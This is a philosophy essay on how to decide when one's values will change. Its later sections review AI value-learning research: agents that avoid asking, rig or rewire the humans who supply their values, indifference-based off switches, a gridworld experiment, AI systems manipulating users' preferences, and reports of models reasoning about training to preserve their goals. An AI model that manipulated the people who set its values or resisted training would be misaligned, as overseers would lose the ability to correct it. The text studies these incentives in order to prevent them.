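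If they do exist, a later opinion can be reasonable even though you should not adopt it now. Pettigrew borrows an example from Titelbaum and Kopec. Ten people with the same evidence each judge whether a hypothesis is true. Nine always agree and are always right, but nobody can predict who will dissent. You judge that the hypothesis is true, so your credence is 0.9. If you then ask one of the others at random, your credence should rise to 1 if she agrees and fall to 0.5 if she disagrees. The same reasoning applies if the other nine are your later selves. Learning that one of them will have credence 0.9 should raise your credence to 1, and learning that one will have credence 0.1 should lower it to 0.5. You should not adopt the later self's credence in either case.

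Pettigrew concludes that an objectivist should decide by her present credences, after treating her later ones as evidence. Franklin might end up deferring to the later view, keeping the present one or moving partway between them. But the ten judges have a track record, and Franklin has none to consult. People can check whether it rained, but they have no similar way to check whether retired people weigh health against education better than young people do.

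Pettigrew rejects objectivism for a different reason. The objectivist needs there to be a fact about whether a life spent in nature is better than one spent among books, and by exactly how much. That is harder to accept than the claim that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger, which most people will agree with.

### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

David Lewis had argued in 1988 that one simple way of turning desires into beliefs conflicts with decision theory. His target was the thesis of *desire as belief*, on which a rational person desires A exactly as strongly as she believes that A would be good. Write G for "A would be good", so that the desirability of A equals P(G). *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) sets out a version of the argument:

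1. Learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is. This premise is *Invariance*.
2. If desire as belief holds both before and after she learns A, her credence in G must stay the same, so P(G) = P(G | A).
3. Other evidence can upset this equality. Suppose she starts with a credence of 1/4 in each combination of A or not-A with G or not-G. If she learns "A or G", her credence in G rises to 2/3, but her credence in G given A is still 1/2.

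So a person who conditionalizes can't be sure of satisfying the thesis for long. Step 3 uses the same kind of evidence as the counterexample to Pettigrew's proof.

The reply is that Invariance is false in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis was using. Jeffrey measured the desirability of A by how welcome the news of A would be. If you are almost certain to survive the day, hearing that you will is hardly news, though hearing the opposite would be dreadful. As your credence in A approaches 1, its desirability approaches that of no news at all. Lewis defended Invariance by considering possibilities so specific that each includes a hypothesis about what is good, so a change of opinion about the good couldn't change its desirability. According to *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, this defence requires propositions that describe their own goodness, and someone who thinks desires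 follow beliefs about the good needn't accept that such propositions exist.

The simple thesis fails anyway. Suppose your friends Ann and Bob fall overboard. You are nearly certain that saving Ann would be good, and you want to save both about twice as much as you want to save her alone. The thesis would then require your credence that saving both would be good to be about twice a number close to 1, but credences can't exceed 1. John Broome's alternative, *desire as expectation*, makes the desirability of A the expected amount of good if A is true. Pettigrew's objectivist holds much the same view, so Lewis's argument doesn't refute the objectivist's position.

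To make Broome's thesis fit Jeffrey's theory, however, *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* lets the content of "the world is good to degree 9" change with the agent's desires. This is a problem because belief reflection compares two credences in the *same* claim. If Effie means something different by "good to degree 9" when she is 30, she can't use her later credence in it as a guide now. An objectivist can answer that the ranking of possible worlds stays fixed and only the scale changes, as when converting Fahrenheit to Celsius. Effie would then have to convert her later ratings to her present scale before averaging them.

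### Present values, later values or a mixture

If values aren't beliefs, Fernando's later preference for his children is no evidence that he is wrong about charity today. He could still decide by his present values alone. Derek Parfit objected that *subjectivism*, which bases a person's reasons on her desires, can't explain why her future reasons should count now. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks Parfit was partly right, because future reasons sometimes have authority in present deliberation. But some subjectivists hold that only current desires are fundamental sources of reasons.

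Deciding by later values alone has the opposite fault, because it implies that people should take on any values they could easily satisfy, even if they think little of those values now.

Pettigrew's argument for a mixture starts from group decisions. Suppose you must choose on behalf of several people who share the same utilities but have different credences. If you listen to everyone and then use your own updated credences, nobody can complain that you were unfair, because you were all trying to find the truth. But if the others have different utilities and you use only your own, they can complain, because there was no shared aim that your utilities met better than theirs. Pettigrew thinks the same is true of one person's past, present and later selves. In a later summary of the book, Pettigrew describes the person who chooses as "a corporate entity" made up of these selves.

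One can resist the comparison. Other people exist whatever you decide, whereas some of Effie's later selves will exist only if she makes a particular choice, and a self that never exists can't complain of neglect. Pettigrew's rule partly respects this, because each possible future is rated only by the selves who live in it:

V(a) = Σ P₀ᵃ(s) × [Σ αₛ,ᵢ × Uₛ,ᵢ(a, s)].

The outer sum runs over the possible futures s, weighted by present credences. The inner sum averages the utilities that the selves in s give to the outcome of doing a in s, using weights α that add up to 1 in each future.

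Aneri can train as a police officer or work as a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, so conservation work suits her better, but she knows that police work tends to make people value conformity more. Pettigrew cites research by Bardi and colleagues suggesting that the training itself causes such changes.

| | Aneri's present rating | Her later rating, if she chooses this job |
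|---|---|---|
| Police | 3 | 10 |
| Conservation | 5 | 5 |

If she gives her present self a weight of α, her later self 1 − α and her past selves nothing, police work scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation scores 5. She should join the police if α is below 5/7. As a police officer, she would rate conservation at only 1, but the calculation leaves this rating out because she never becomes a police officer if she chooses conservation.

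Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves who share more of one's memories, beliefs and experiences, and to those whose relevant values are closer to one's present values, but he doesn't specify exact weights. Equal weights would too often reward people for changing their values to fit their circumstances, which is a form of steering.

For Fernando, suppose that joining the charity scheme rates 10 now and 4 on retirement, while declining rates 6 now and 9 on retirement. He should join if his present self's weight is above 5/9. Pettigrew expects him to join even if his later self will feel very strongly against it, because the more extreme those later values become, the further they are from his present ones and the less weight they get. Whether this holds depends on how quickly the weight falls. If the later self's weight halves each time its preference doubles in strength, its influence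 stays constant. If the weight falls more slowly than that, a later self with strong enough preferences will still determine the choice.

A mixture can also overrule a preference that all the selves share. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*. Maura would rate a biopic at 3 and a political drama at −5, and is 75% sure it is a biopic. Noni's ratings and credences are the reverse. Each expects a utility of 1 from going and 0 from staying at home, so both want to go. But the average of their ratings is −1 for either kind of film, so the mixture favours staying at home. Two selves of one person could differ in the same way. Pettigrew accepts this result because Maura and Noni agree only by accident, each relying on a belief the other rejects. He also requires the description of outcomes to include everything any of the selves will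 ever care about, so that the verdict doesn't vary with how finely the outcomes are described.

### Putting two selves on one scale

Aneri's numbers can guide her choice only if her two selves use the same scale. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so her police self's ratings of 10 for police work and 1 for conservation express the same preferences as ratings of 4 and −5. With the second pair, police work would score 3α + 4(1 − α), which is below 5 whatever the weights, so she should choose conservation. Her choice therefore depends on how the two selves' scales compare, and neither self's preferences settle that.

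Pettigrew considers several ways to make it:

- **Give every self's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1.** A man who keeps imagining more horrible tortures would then raise his utility for lemon ice cream, because each new horror pushes everything else up the scale.
- **Find two outcomes whose value hasn't changed.** Aneri might say that she likes chocolate and vanilla ice cream exactly as much as before. But as a police officer, she eats any ice cream in a life that she now rates differently, so the outcomes as a whole have changed in value.
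- **Find a difference that hasn't changed.** She may still prefer chocolate to vanilla by the same amount. This fixes the unit but not the zero, and she needs both because her two options lead to different later selves.
- **Match a change over time with a difference at one time.** She might judge that her rating of a certain life has risen by exactly as much as the gap between two lives she used to compare. Two suitable judgments of this kind fix both the unit and the zero.

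Pettigrew adopts the last of these. It works as a way of measuring, but the later Aneri is best placed to make the judgments, because she can remember how she used to feel. When Aneri chooses a job, she has to guess what those judgments would be. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* that people often can't put themselves in the place of such a later self, and parenthood is one of the main examples. Aneri therefore has to imagine the most in the cases the mixture was designed for.

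### Whether changing weights are irrational

Anyone who gives extra weight to her present self will change her preferences as time passes, because a different self will then be the present one. Like Arntzenius's customer at the juice stand, she can be charged for each change. Pettigrew's example is a theatregoer with a free ticket to *In the Heights* who pays a little in the morning to swap it for one to *Hamilton*, and pays again in the afternoon to swap back. Arif Ahmed argued that, because people can be exploited in this way, it is irrational to care less about later selves on the grounds that one is less closely connected to them.

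Giving all selves the same fixed weight would prevent such losses, but Pettigrew thinks it would alienate people from their own decisions, since a self fifty years away would count as much as the one now choosing. His main answer is that being exploitable doesn't make someone irrational. The theatregoer does badly in this pair of choices, but no other set of preferences would do better in every choice she might face, as judged by both her morning and her afternoon self. If she had wanted *In the Heights* all day, she would have saved the money. But if she had faced only one choice, in the morning, with that same preference, she would have picked the show her actual morning self considers worse.

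Pettigrew contrasts this with credences that break the rules of probability. For any such set of credences, there is another that does better on average over all the bets a person might be offered, however the world turns out. This comparison is possible because the value of the winnings stays fixed. When a person's values change, there is no fixed standard for comparing the alternatives.

The answer rebuts the charge that changing one's preferences is irrational in itself. The loss is still harmful, since the morning and afternoon selves would both rather have kept the money. But she can avoid it as the juice customer can, without giving up either preference.

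### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often make a choice because they predict they'll be glad they did. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with a harmless case: if I work on my paper tonight instead of going to a film, I'll be glad tomorrow, so I should work. But a fourteen-year-old considering having a baby could reason the same way. She would love the child and wouldn't wish she had waited, yet it seems clear that she should wait.

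Harman sets aside cases in which the gladness would be unreasonable or would rest on misleading evidence, since neither is true of the girl's love for her child. The reasoning seems to rest on a principle called *Reflection for Desires*. If you reasonably expect that you will reasonably prefer something, and that you won't then be in a worse position to judge the facts or the values, you should prefer it now. Harman points out that the principle applies only once you have settled on a choice, because until then you can't predict which preference you will have. The reasoning must fail in at least some cases, because the girl would be glad whichever she did, so it would imply both that she should have the baby now and that she shouldn't.

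Pettigrew offers a diagnosis using a similar case. Deborah wants a child but is carrying a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk, but she will have a different child. Whichever child she has, she will love it and prefer having had it to having had the other. Suppose her ratings are:

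| | Present rating | Later rating of this choice | Later rating of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceive now | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Wait | 10 | 12 | 1 |

Deborah predicts that she will be glad by comparing the last two columns within a row. Pettigrew holds that this comparison is irrelevant and that she should instead compare the first two columns *between* rows, to see how well each choice would go by the values of the selves who would live with it. Her later ratings of the two choices are equal, so her present preference decides between them. With equal weights, waiting scores 11 and conceiving now scores 7.

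Another of his examples shows why your later self's view of the option you didn't choose shouldn't count. One pill makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. A second makes you hate both, but chocolate slightly less. You can have the first pill followed by sorbet, or the second followed by chocolate. You should take the first pill and the sorbet, even though you would then rather have had the chocolate. The same goes for Cheragh. If she writes a novel, doing so will raise her literary standards and she will wish she hadn't written it, but if she doesn't write it, she will regret that too. Her regrets don't settle whether she should write it, because each is about the option she didn't choose.

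The diagnosis is right about the comparison, but the mixture favours waiting in Deborah's case only because her later ratings are equal. Suppose caring for a child with a tragic prognosis would deepen her attachment so much that she would later rate conceiving now at 22. With equal weights, conceiving now would score 12 and waiting would still score 11. Pettigrew could give the more devoted self less weight, but the strength of Deborah's attachment seems the wrong thing to argue about. The obvious reason to wait is the child's illness, which the mixture counts only to the extent that it affects Deborah's own utilities.

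Expecting to be glad of a choice is good evidence for it when the gladness comes from values one already holds. The writer who works on her paper already wants it finished, and picturing tomorrow morning reminds her how much. Gladness can't support a choice in this way if the person approves only because the choice changed her values. Pettigrew later took up a related worry that Cass Sunstein and Paul had raised about *nudges*, arrangements that prompt people toward a particular option. If a nudge counts as legitimate whenever people approve of it afterwards, it may count as legitimate only because it changed their values.

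### How well people foresee their own values

All these methods rely on forecasts of what one will later care about. The best-known evidence on such forecasts comes from *The End of History Illusion* (2013), by Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson. They surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some predicted how much they would change over the next ten years, and others reported how much they had changed over the last ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people a decade older reported. The researchers concluded that people recognize how much they have changed but wrongly expect to stay much as they are.

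This comparison faces two objections. The older group's reports depend on memory, so the gap might arise because people exaggerate how different they used to be. The gap could also arise without anyone making a mistake. Suppose someone rates the importance of tradition at 5 and thinks her rating in ten years is equally likely to be 3, 5 or 7. If she has to give a single prediction, she should say 5, which looks like a forecast of no change. Yet people like her will change by an average of 1.33 points, up or down, and will later report that change accurately. She resembles Nora, whose expected credence in rain equals her present credence even though she is sure the barometer will change it.

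A better test would follow the same people for ten years and ask them at the start for a range of possible ratings. Until there is firm evidence from such tests, it is safer to consider several possible later selves than to rely on one best guess, and to ask people who have already made the choice how it changed them. Considering several later selves can change a decision even if the average forecast is sound. If Aneri thinks there is only an even chance that police work will change her values, and that otherwise she will go on rating it at 3, her expected later rating falls from 10 to 6.5. She should then join the police only if she gives her present self a weight below 3/7, instead of below 5/7 as before.

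## How to test for steering when an agent can influence its later values

Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, values seriousness in everything he reads, watches and talks about. He has a dry wit and could enjoy joking with his friends, but he thinks it a waste of time. Still, he would like to value frivolity a little more. His friend Gail seems to have the balance right, and he feels sure that his preferences will gradually come to match hers if he spends more time with her. Unlike Aneri, whose values would change as a side effect of police work, Giang would be choosing his company in order to change his values.

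One proposal, close to a view of Edna Ullmann-Margalit's, is that Giang should follow his preferences *about* his preferences and see more of Gail. Pettigrew objects that these higher-order preferences can change too. Someone may be content to prefer a childless life, then become a parent who is equally content to prefer parenthood, so the question of which self to follow arises again for the higher-order preferences. He also sees no obvious reason why the higher-order preference should take priority when the two levels conflict, since Giang could equally well stop wishing he were different.

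Gail might teach Giang something about what is worth valuing, or might only replace one taste with another. Research on artificial agents offers a way to test which of these would happen.

### Cake or death

Programming good values directly into an artificial agent is very hard, so some designers would rather have it learn them from people. But the agent already has some values while it is learning others, and it may use them to influence which values it learns. Armstrong called this *motivated value selection*. The agent might question carefully chosen people, wait until they are tired, or ask leading questions. A more powerful agent might threaten people, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers it wants.

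His example takes its name from an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent has credence 0.5 in each of two utility functions. One counts 1 for every cake the agent bakes, and the other counts 1 for every death it causes. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask a human which function is correct. Whatever the human says will settle the matter for the agent. (Armstrong doesn't assume that there are moral facts. A function is "correct" if the agent's program treats it as correct.)

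An agent that doesn't ask will cause three deaths, because it rates them at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and a cake at only 0.5. If it asks, it will bake a cake or cause three deaths, depending on the answer. A badly designed agent rates both results by its present values, so asking is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1, and it prefers not to ask. Its mistake is to judge later actions by values that it will no longer have when it acts. The first condition in Armstrong's 2015 paper corrects this by rating each possible world w with the credences the agent would have in that world:

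V(a) = Σ P₀(w | a) × [Σ P(U is correct | w) × U(w)].

Asking is now worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

This isn't enough if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it has worked out from earlier conversations that the human will say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, for a value of 1. If it doesn't ask, its credences will stay at 0.5 and it will cause three deaths, for an expected value of 1.5. It therefore avoids asking, even though it knows the answer. Armstrong compares this to plausible deniability.

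| | Ask | Don't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown, rated by present values | 1 | 1.5 |
| Answer unknown, rated by later values | 2 | 1.5 |
| Answer sure to be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |
| Answer sure to be "cake", and the agent can make three cakes or one death | 3 | 1.5 |

In the last row, the agent would give up almost 1.5 units of utility to be told something it already knows.

### Conservation of expected ethics

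To remove this incentive, Armstrong proposed conservation of expected ethics, which applies belief reflection to values. For every candidate utility function U and every action a,

E₀[P₁(U is correct) | a] = P₀(U is correct).

An agent that satisfies this condition can still learn a lot. The answer to a question may move its credence from 0.5 to 0 or 1, as long as it considers the two outcomes equally likely beforehand.

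The agent that knows the human will say "cake" fails the test. Its expected later credence in the cake function is 1 if it asks and 0.5 if it doesn't, and its present credence can't equal both. To pass, it must already be certain that the cake function is correct. It would then bake a cake whether or not it asked, so it would gain nothing by staying silent.

Suppose Giang has credence 0.2 that a more frivolous life would be better. He is sure that this will rise to 0.9 if he spends a year with Gail and stay at 0.2 otherwise. He fails the test too. If he thinks the year would teach him something, he should raise his credence now. If he keeps it at 0.2, he is treating Gail's company as an influence, not as evidence. Spending the year with her would then be steering, which isn't wrong in itself, since a person may have good reasons to reshape his own tastes. The same behaviour is a more serious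 fault in an agent whose designers want it to learn its values from other people.

Armstrong found that an agent can pass this test and still have a reason to avoid the truth. Suppose the agent has credence 0.5 in each of two value functions, which count different things. It can make three of one thing or only one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. It plans to make three of whichever is easier, for an expected value of 1.5. Now suppose a reliable person is about to say that the correct function is the one that is harder to satisfy. If the agent listens, it will make one of the harder thing, for a value of 1. Its expected later credence in each function is 0.5 whether or not it listens, so it satisfies conservation of expected ethics. But by its present estimate, it does better by not listening.

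Ordinary bad news doesn't create this incentive. A homeowner who suspects that her house has burned down can't save it by refusing to answer the phone. Here the agent knows what the speaker will say but won't believe it until it hears it, so refusing to listen does change which results it will count as good. Armstrong's second condition therefore extends the test to credences conditional on any fact h:

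E₀[P₁(U is correct | h) | a] = P₀(U is correct | h).

If h is "cakes are harder to make", the agent must now be certain of the cake function supposing h is true, whether or not it plans to listen. Armstrong admitted that he didn't know how to design such an agent, and that the facts h can stand for might need to be limited.

### Rewiring the people who answer

A year later, Armstrong (2016), in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, listed five things an agent might do if its values depend on people's answers:

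1. Not ask.
2. Ask casually.
3. Ask emphatically.
4. Build a robot that randomly rewires people to give one answer or the other.
5. Build a robot that works out how people are going to answer, then rewires them to give the opposite answer.

All five pass the basic test if the agent considers two utility functions equally likely. To see how much this depends on the credence being 0.5, suppose the agent will become certain of whichever function people name, and that its current credence in one of them, U, equals its credence that people would name U if left alone.

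| | Expected later credence in U, if it is now 0.5 | Expected later credence in U, if it is now 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't ask | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Ask, casually or emphatically | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Rewire people according to a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rewire people according to a coin weighted 0.7 toward U | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Rewire people to give the opposite answer | 0.5 | 0.3 |

If the agent's present credence in U is 0.7, reversing people's answers fails the test, and so does the fair coin. But the agent can pass by using a coin weighted 0.7 toward U. It would then have only a 58% chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) of adopting the function that people would have named. The test constrains only the average of the agent's later credences, so the agent can pass even if those credences don't depend on what people think.

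Passing the test removes one motive for rewiring, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to prefer asking. In the original version of cake or death, where the agent can't predict the answer, asking and both kinds of rewiring are each worth 2. If building the robot loses slightly less utility than waiting for a reply, the agent will build the robot.

Nora wouldn't learn anything about rain from a barometer whose needle she had set by tossing a coin. If she had reversed the dial, she would read it backwards. An agent that took people's answers as evidence of something else would likewise ignore answers it had randomized and invert answers it had reversed. This agent takes such answers at face value because its program defines the correct function as the one people's answers indicate.

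The conditional test can detect this, provided the facts it covers include what people would have said if left alone. Given that they would have named U, the agent's expected later credence in U is 1 if it asks them, 0.7 if it uses the weighted coin and 0 if it reverses their answers. Its present credence in U, conditional on the same fact, can't equal all three.

### Comparison with weak desire reflection

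In a comment on Armstrong's post, Ryan Carey suggested that conservation of expected ethics is roughly Arntzenius's weak desire reflection. Both principles forbid certain predictable changes, but conservation of expected ethics is closer to belief reflection because it concerns credences about which utility function is correct. Armstrong's 2015 paper presented it as an analogue of van Fraassen's principle.

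The two principles also cover different changes. Weak desire reflection covers only changes that come from conditionalizing on evidence, so it doesn't apply to Giang if Gail's company merely alters his tastes, or to an agent that adopts whatever values a rewired person names. Conservation of expected ethics covers these changes too, which makes it useful as a test for steering.

An agent's credences about values can also balance when its desires do not. The agent that is about to hear that the harder task is the right one now rates "make the easier thing" at 1.5 but knows it will soon rate it at 0. Conversely, suppose two utility functions agree about everything the agent can do this week but disagree about next week. If the agent pushes its credence in one of them from 0.5 to 1, it violates conservation of expected ethics, but its ratings of this week's options do not change.

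The principles agree about an agent that treats the correct utility function as an unknown fact, learns about it only by conditionalizing, rates options by what they would bring about, and gets no evidence about the function from its own choices. Such an agent automatically satisfies both principles, so Carey's comparison is most accurate when there is no steering.

### Making the agent indifferent

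Designers could instead let the agent's values change predictably but make sure that it gains nothing by influencing the change. *Proper value learning through indifference* introduces this idea with a donor who gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and thinks that money given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. If a friend wants him to switch to Oxfam, the friend must give £9 to the malaria charity. The donor's £10 will still do £1 worth of good by his standards, so he neither gains nor loses. In principle, an agent could be compensated for a change of values in the same way. Gandhi's compensation for becoming a murderer would be the difference in value, by his present values, between what he would do if he stayed the same and what he would do after the change.

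Designers can pay an artificial agent in utility. When its utility function changes from u to v, Armstrong's formula sets its new utility to

v − E(v | the change happens) + E(u | the change does not happen) + C,

where C contains the constants left over from earlier changes. Suppose the agent values only deaths and expects to cause three. If its designers switch it to valuing cakes, it expects to bake one. Its utility after the switch is the number of cakes, minus 1, plus 3. The expected value is 3, exactly what it would have been without the switch. Stocking the kitchen for ten cakes beforehand wouldn't help, because the formula would then subtract 10. Armstrong proved that such an agent pursues u before the change and v after it, and gains nothing from either blocking or encouraging the change.

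Measuring both terms by the old values, as with Gandhi's price, can leave the agent with an incentive to switch. Suppose the new function is the old one with 10 added to the value of every outcome. The agent would behave the same after the change, so the compensation would be zero. But it would gain 10 units by switching, and it would make sacrifices to bring the switch about.

The formula also needs an estimate of what would happen without the change. Armstrong's solution is to send the instruction through a random process that has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. The agent can then consider the case where it is blocked without holding false beliefs. He first used this device for an off switch, giving an agent the same utility whether or not the shutdown signal got through.

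The drawback of indifference is that the agent plans as if its values will never change. If it can increase u by 5 now or by 8 after the change, it will wait for the 8, but by then it will no longer care about u and won't pursue the increase. It will also sacrifice anything it is going to value later for a tiny gain by its present values. Armstrong, crediting Soares and colleagues, adds that the agent may not maintain the machinery that updates its values and may build other agents that lack it.

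One reader of *Proper value learning through indifference* objected that a saboteur could change the agent's values as easily as its designers could. The reply was that the agent would be indifferent only to changes made in an approved way, such as through certain conversations with certain people, and would resist all others. That is a fair answer, but the difficulty is then to define the approved way. If the agent can easily arrange what its programmers will say in an approved conversation, indifference removes its motive for doing so but gives it no reason to refrain or to listen to people.

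### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Rewiring is possible because people's answers both inform the agent and determine what counts as correct. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) separates these two roles. In the paper, a *history* is everything an agent does and observes, and a *reward function* gives each complete history a score. A *learning process* gives the probability that each reward function is the right one, given a complete history.

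A learning process is *unriggable* if the average of the reward functions the agent might learn, weighted by their probabilities, is the same whatever the agent plans to do. This is much the same requirement as conservation of expected ethics. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone determines how likely each reward function is to be correct, and the agent's history only provides evidence about the environment:

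P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

Here R is a reward function, h is now a complete history, and the sum is over the possible environments μ. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, for the same reason that Nora's expected credence in rain equals her current credence.

The main example is a child who wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor and will accept the answer of whichever parent she asks.

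| What the child believes about her parents | Chance of "banker" if she asks her mother | Chance of "banker" if she asks her father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

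The middle row is the hardest to understand. In one possible world, her mother would say "banker" and her father "doctor". If the child asks her mother, she becomes certain of banking without knowing what her father would have said, so banking must be correct in this world. If she asks her father, she becomes certain of medicine, so medicine must be correct in it too. So there is no fact about this world for her to discover by asking.

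An influenceable process can be exploited even if it is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play chess as white or as black, and the agent is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to invert the reward without changing which side it will play. Either way, it has a 1/2 chance of ending up with a reward for white winning, so the process is unriggable. The agent will choose to invert, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning. This is the same trick as reversing people's answers, but here the agent has a strong motive to use it. The process would fail the conditional test from Armstrong's earlier paper because, given that the coin lands heads, inverting completely changes which reward the agent expects.

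Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent that makes the best use of an unriggable process will never choose a policy that is sure to do worse than some other policy by *every* reward function it might learn. With a riggable process, the agent may choose such a policy. Suppose the banking reward is worth 10 and the medical one 1, and the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor". Asking her mother also lowers her score by 1, whichever reward is correct. She still asks her mother, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 she would get after asking her father. Yet asking her father scores higher by both the banking reward (10 against 9) and the medical reward (1 against 0). A process is riggable exactly when one could relabel its reward functions, while preserving averages between them, so that the agent chooses a policy that is sure to do worse than another by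 every reward function.

They also proved a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward functions, and therefore the same best behaviour, so the chess player would still lose on purpose. For the middle row of the table, they construct an equivalent process in which the correct reward is half banking and half medicine when the parents disagree, and 1.5 times the banking reward *minus* half the medical one when both say "banker". If the mother says "banker", these average out to exactly the banking reward. But no parent who recommends banking means that success in medicine should count against the child. Unriggable learning can always be described as discovering facts about the environment, given enough possible environments, but they may be facts that nobody would have chosen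 to make relevant.

### What the agents did in a small world

Armstrong and colleagues proposed making any learning process uninfluenceable by defining the correct reward in terms of what *would* have happened under some default policy. They imagine an agent told to maximize a reward written in an envelope. If the reward is the one someone wrote there an hour ago, the agent can't influence what it has to learn. If it is whatever will be there in an hour, the agent can write its own. If it is whatever *would* have been there in an hour had nobody turned the agent on, the learning is uninfluenceable again. The agent can still write in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from doing so about what somebody else would have written.

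The researchers tested the idea with a simulated robot on a grid of twelve squares. Money lay one step north of the robot and a stethoscope one step south. Its father was one step west and its mother two steps east. Collecting the money earned 10 under the banking reward, collecting the stethoscope earned 1 under the medical reward, and each step reduced the total reward by 0.1. An ordinary agent treated the two rewards as equally likely to be correct until it asked a parent, then accepted the first answer it got. A counterfactual agent treated as correct whichever reward its mother would have named if it had gone straight to her. The researchers trained both agents by trial and error, repeated the training 1,000 times for each set-up, and judged correctness by the mother's answer.

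| Parents' answers | Ordinary agent, by its own estimate | Ordinary agent, by the correct reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent walked to its mother to hear an answer it could already predict, while the counterfactual agent went straight to the money. In the second row, the ordinary agent avoided both parents and took the money, like the agent that refused to ask about cake. In the third row, it asked its father because he was closer, and so learned the wrong reward whenever the parents disagreed. The third row is the most worrying because the process there is unriggable.

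The simulation shows that the incentives are enough to produce this behaviour, but it is too small to show how often the behaviour would arise elsewhere. The repair also requires designers to settle in advance what counts as asking and who counts as a parent, and the choice of the mother was arbitrary. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who keep the power to correct their mistakes therefore also leave the agent able to influence the learning process.

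Training modifies language models in response to their own outputs, and at least some models can reason about this. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, a report for the safety organisation Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, that training could reinforce what it does now and so shape later models. In their examples, the model appears to be protecting goals that it thinks its developers want, but the same reasoning could preserve goals that they don't want. OpenAI has described similar reasoning in one of its internal models, which sometimes asked for its outputs to be left out of training.

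### When the agent influences someone else's values

An artificial agent can also satisfy people by changing what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting a person's way of rating events change over time, partly because of what the agent does. In the paper's simplest example, the agent can either leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. Bob rates being shown them at −100 at first, but at +100 once they have converted him.

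If the system maximizes Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment, it will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, because the later gains outweigh the initial loss. If it uses his initial ratings throughout, it will leave him alone. But if he already believed in conspiracies when the system learned his ratings, it will pull him back whenever he starts to doubt those beliefs. Using a person's initial ratings doesn't always preserve them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial ratings will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he will then rate each step at −10.

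Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably help. A system that optimizes only for the next click won't plan to persuade a user gradually, but it may show clickbait that a system planning further ahead would avoid because it destroys the user's trust.

Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the paths the person's values might take, compared with what they would be under a system that does nothing. This is stricter than conservation of expected ethics. Suppose 70% of people favour U, and a robot rewires each person's values according to a separate coin flip with a 70% chance of choosing U. About 70% will still favour U afterwards, but about 42% of people will have changed sides, and nobody would have if the robot had done nothing.

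A ban on all such influence would also rule out good teaching and therapy. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of their proposals allows influence only if the policy is at least as good as doing nothing according to *every* set of values the person could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this condition. They also point out that the same numbers could describe a different situation in which the influence seems welcome. The mathematics alone therefore may not determine whether influence is legitimate.

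If Giang's serious self rates an evening of jokes as a waste of time, the cautious rule will keep him at home, even though that same self wants to change. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly rate a change from one set of values to another. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives *meta-preferences*, such as Giang's wish to change, a central role as limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs while trying to improve their well-being. This would let Giang authorize a little more frivolity without authorizing every possible change to his values. It doesn't answer Pettigrew's objection that meta-preferences can change too, so a system would also need limits on how it may influence them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to populations, where the effects of alignment also depend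 on who is connected to whom and how much people differ.

Before he sees more of Gail, Giang can make his own case less one-sided by writing down what would count against her way of living, such as finding that she neglects things they both care about, and asking a serious friend to check after a few months. If he thinks there is a real chance of finding something on the list, spending time with her will be partly a way of learning. But he is not consulting her about how to live if he can think of nothing that would put him off, even if she is wise.

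## How to plan in advance when deference fails

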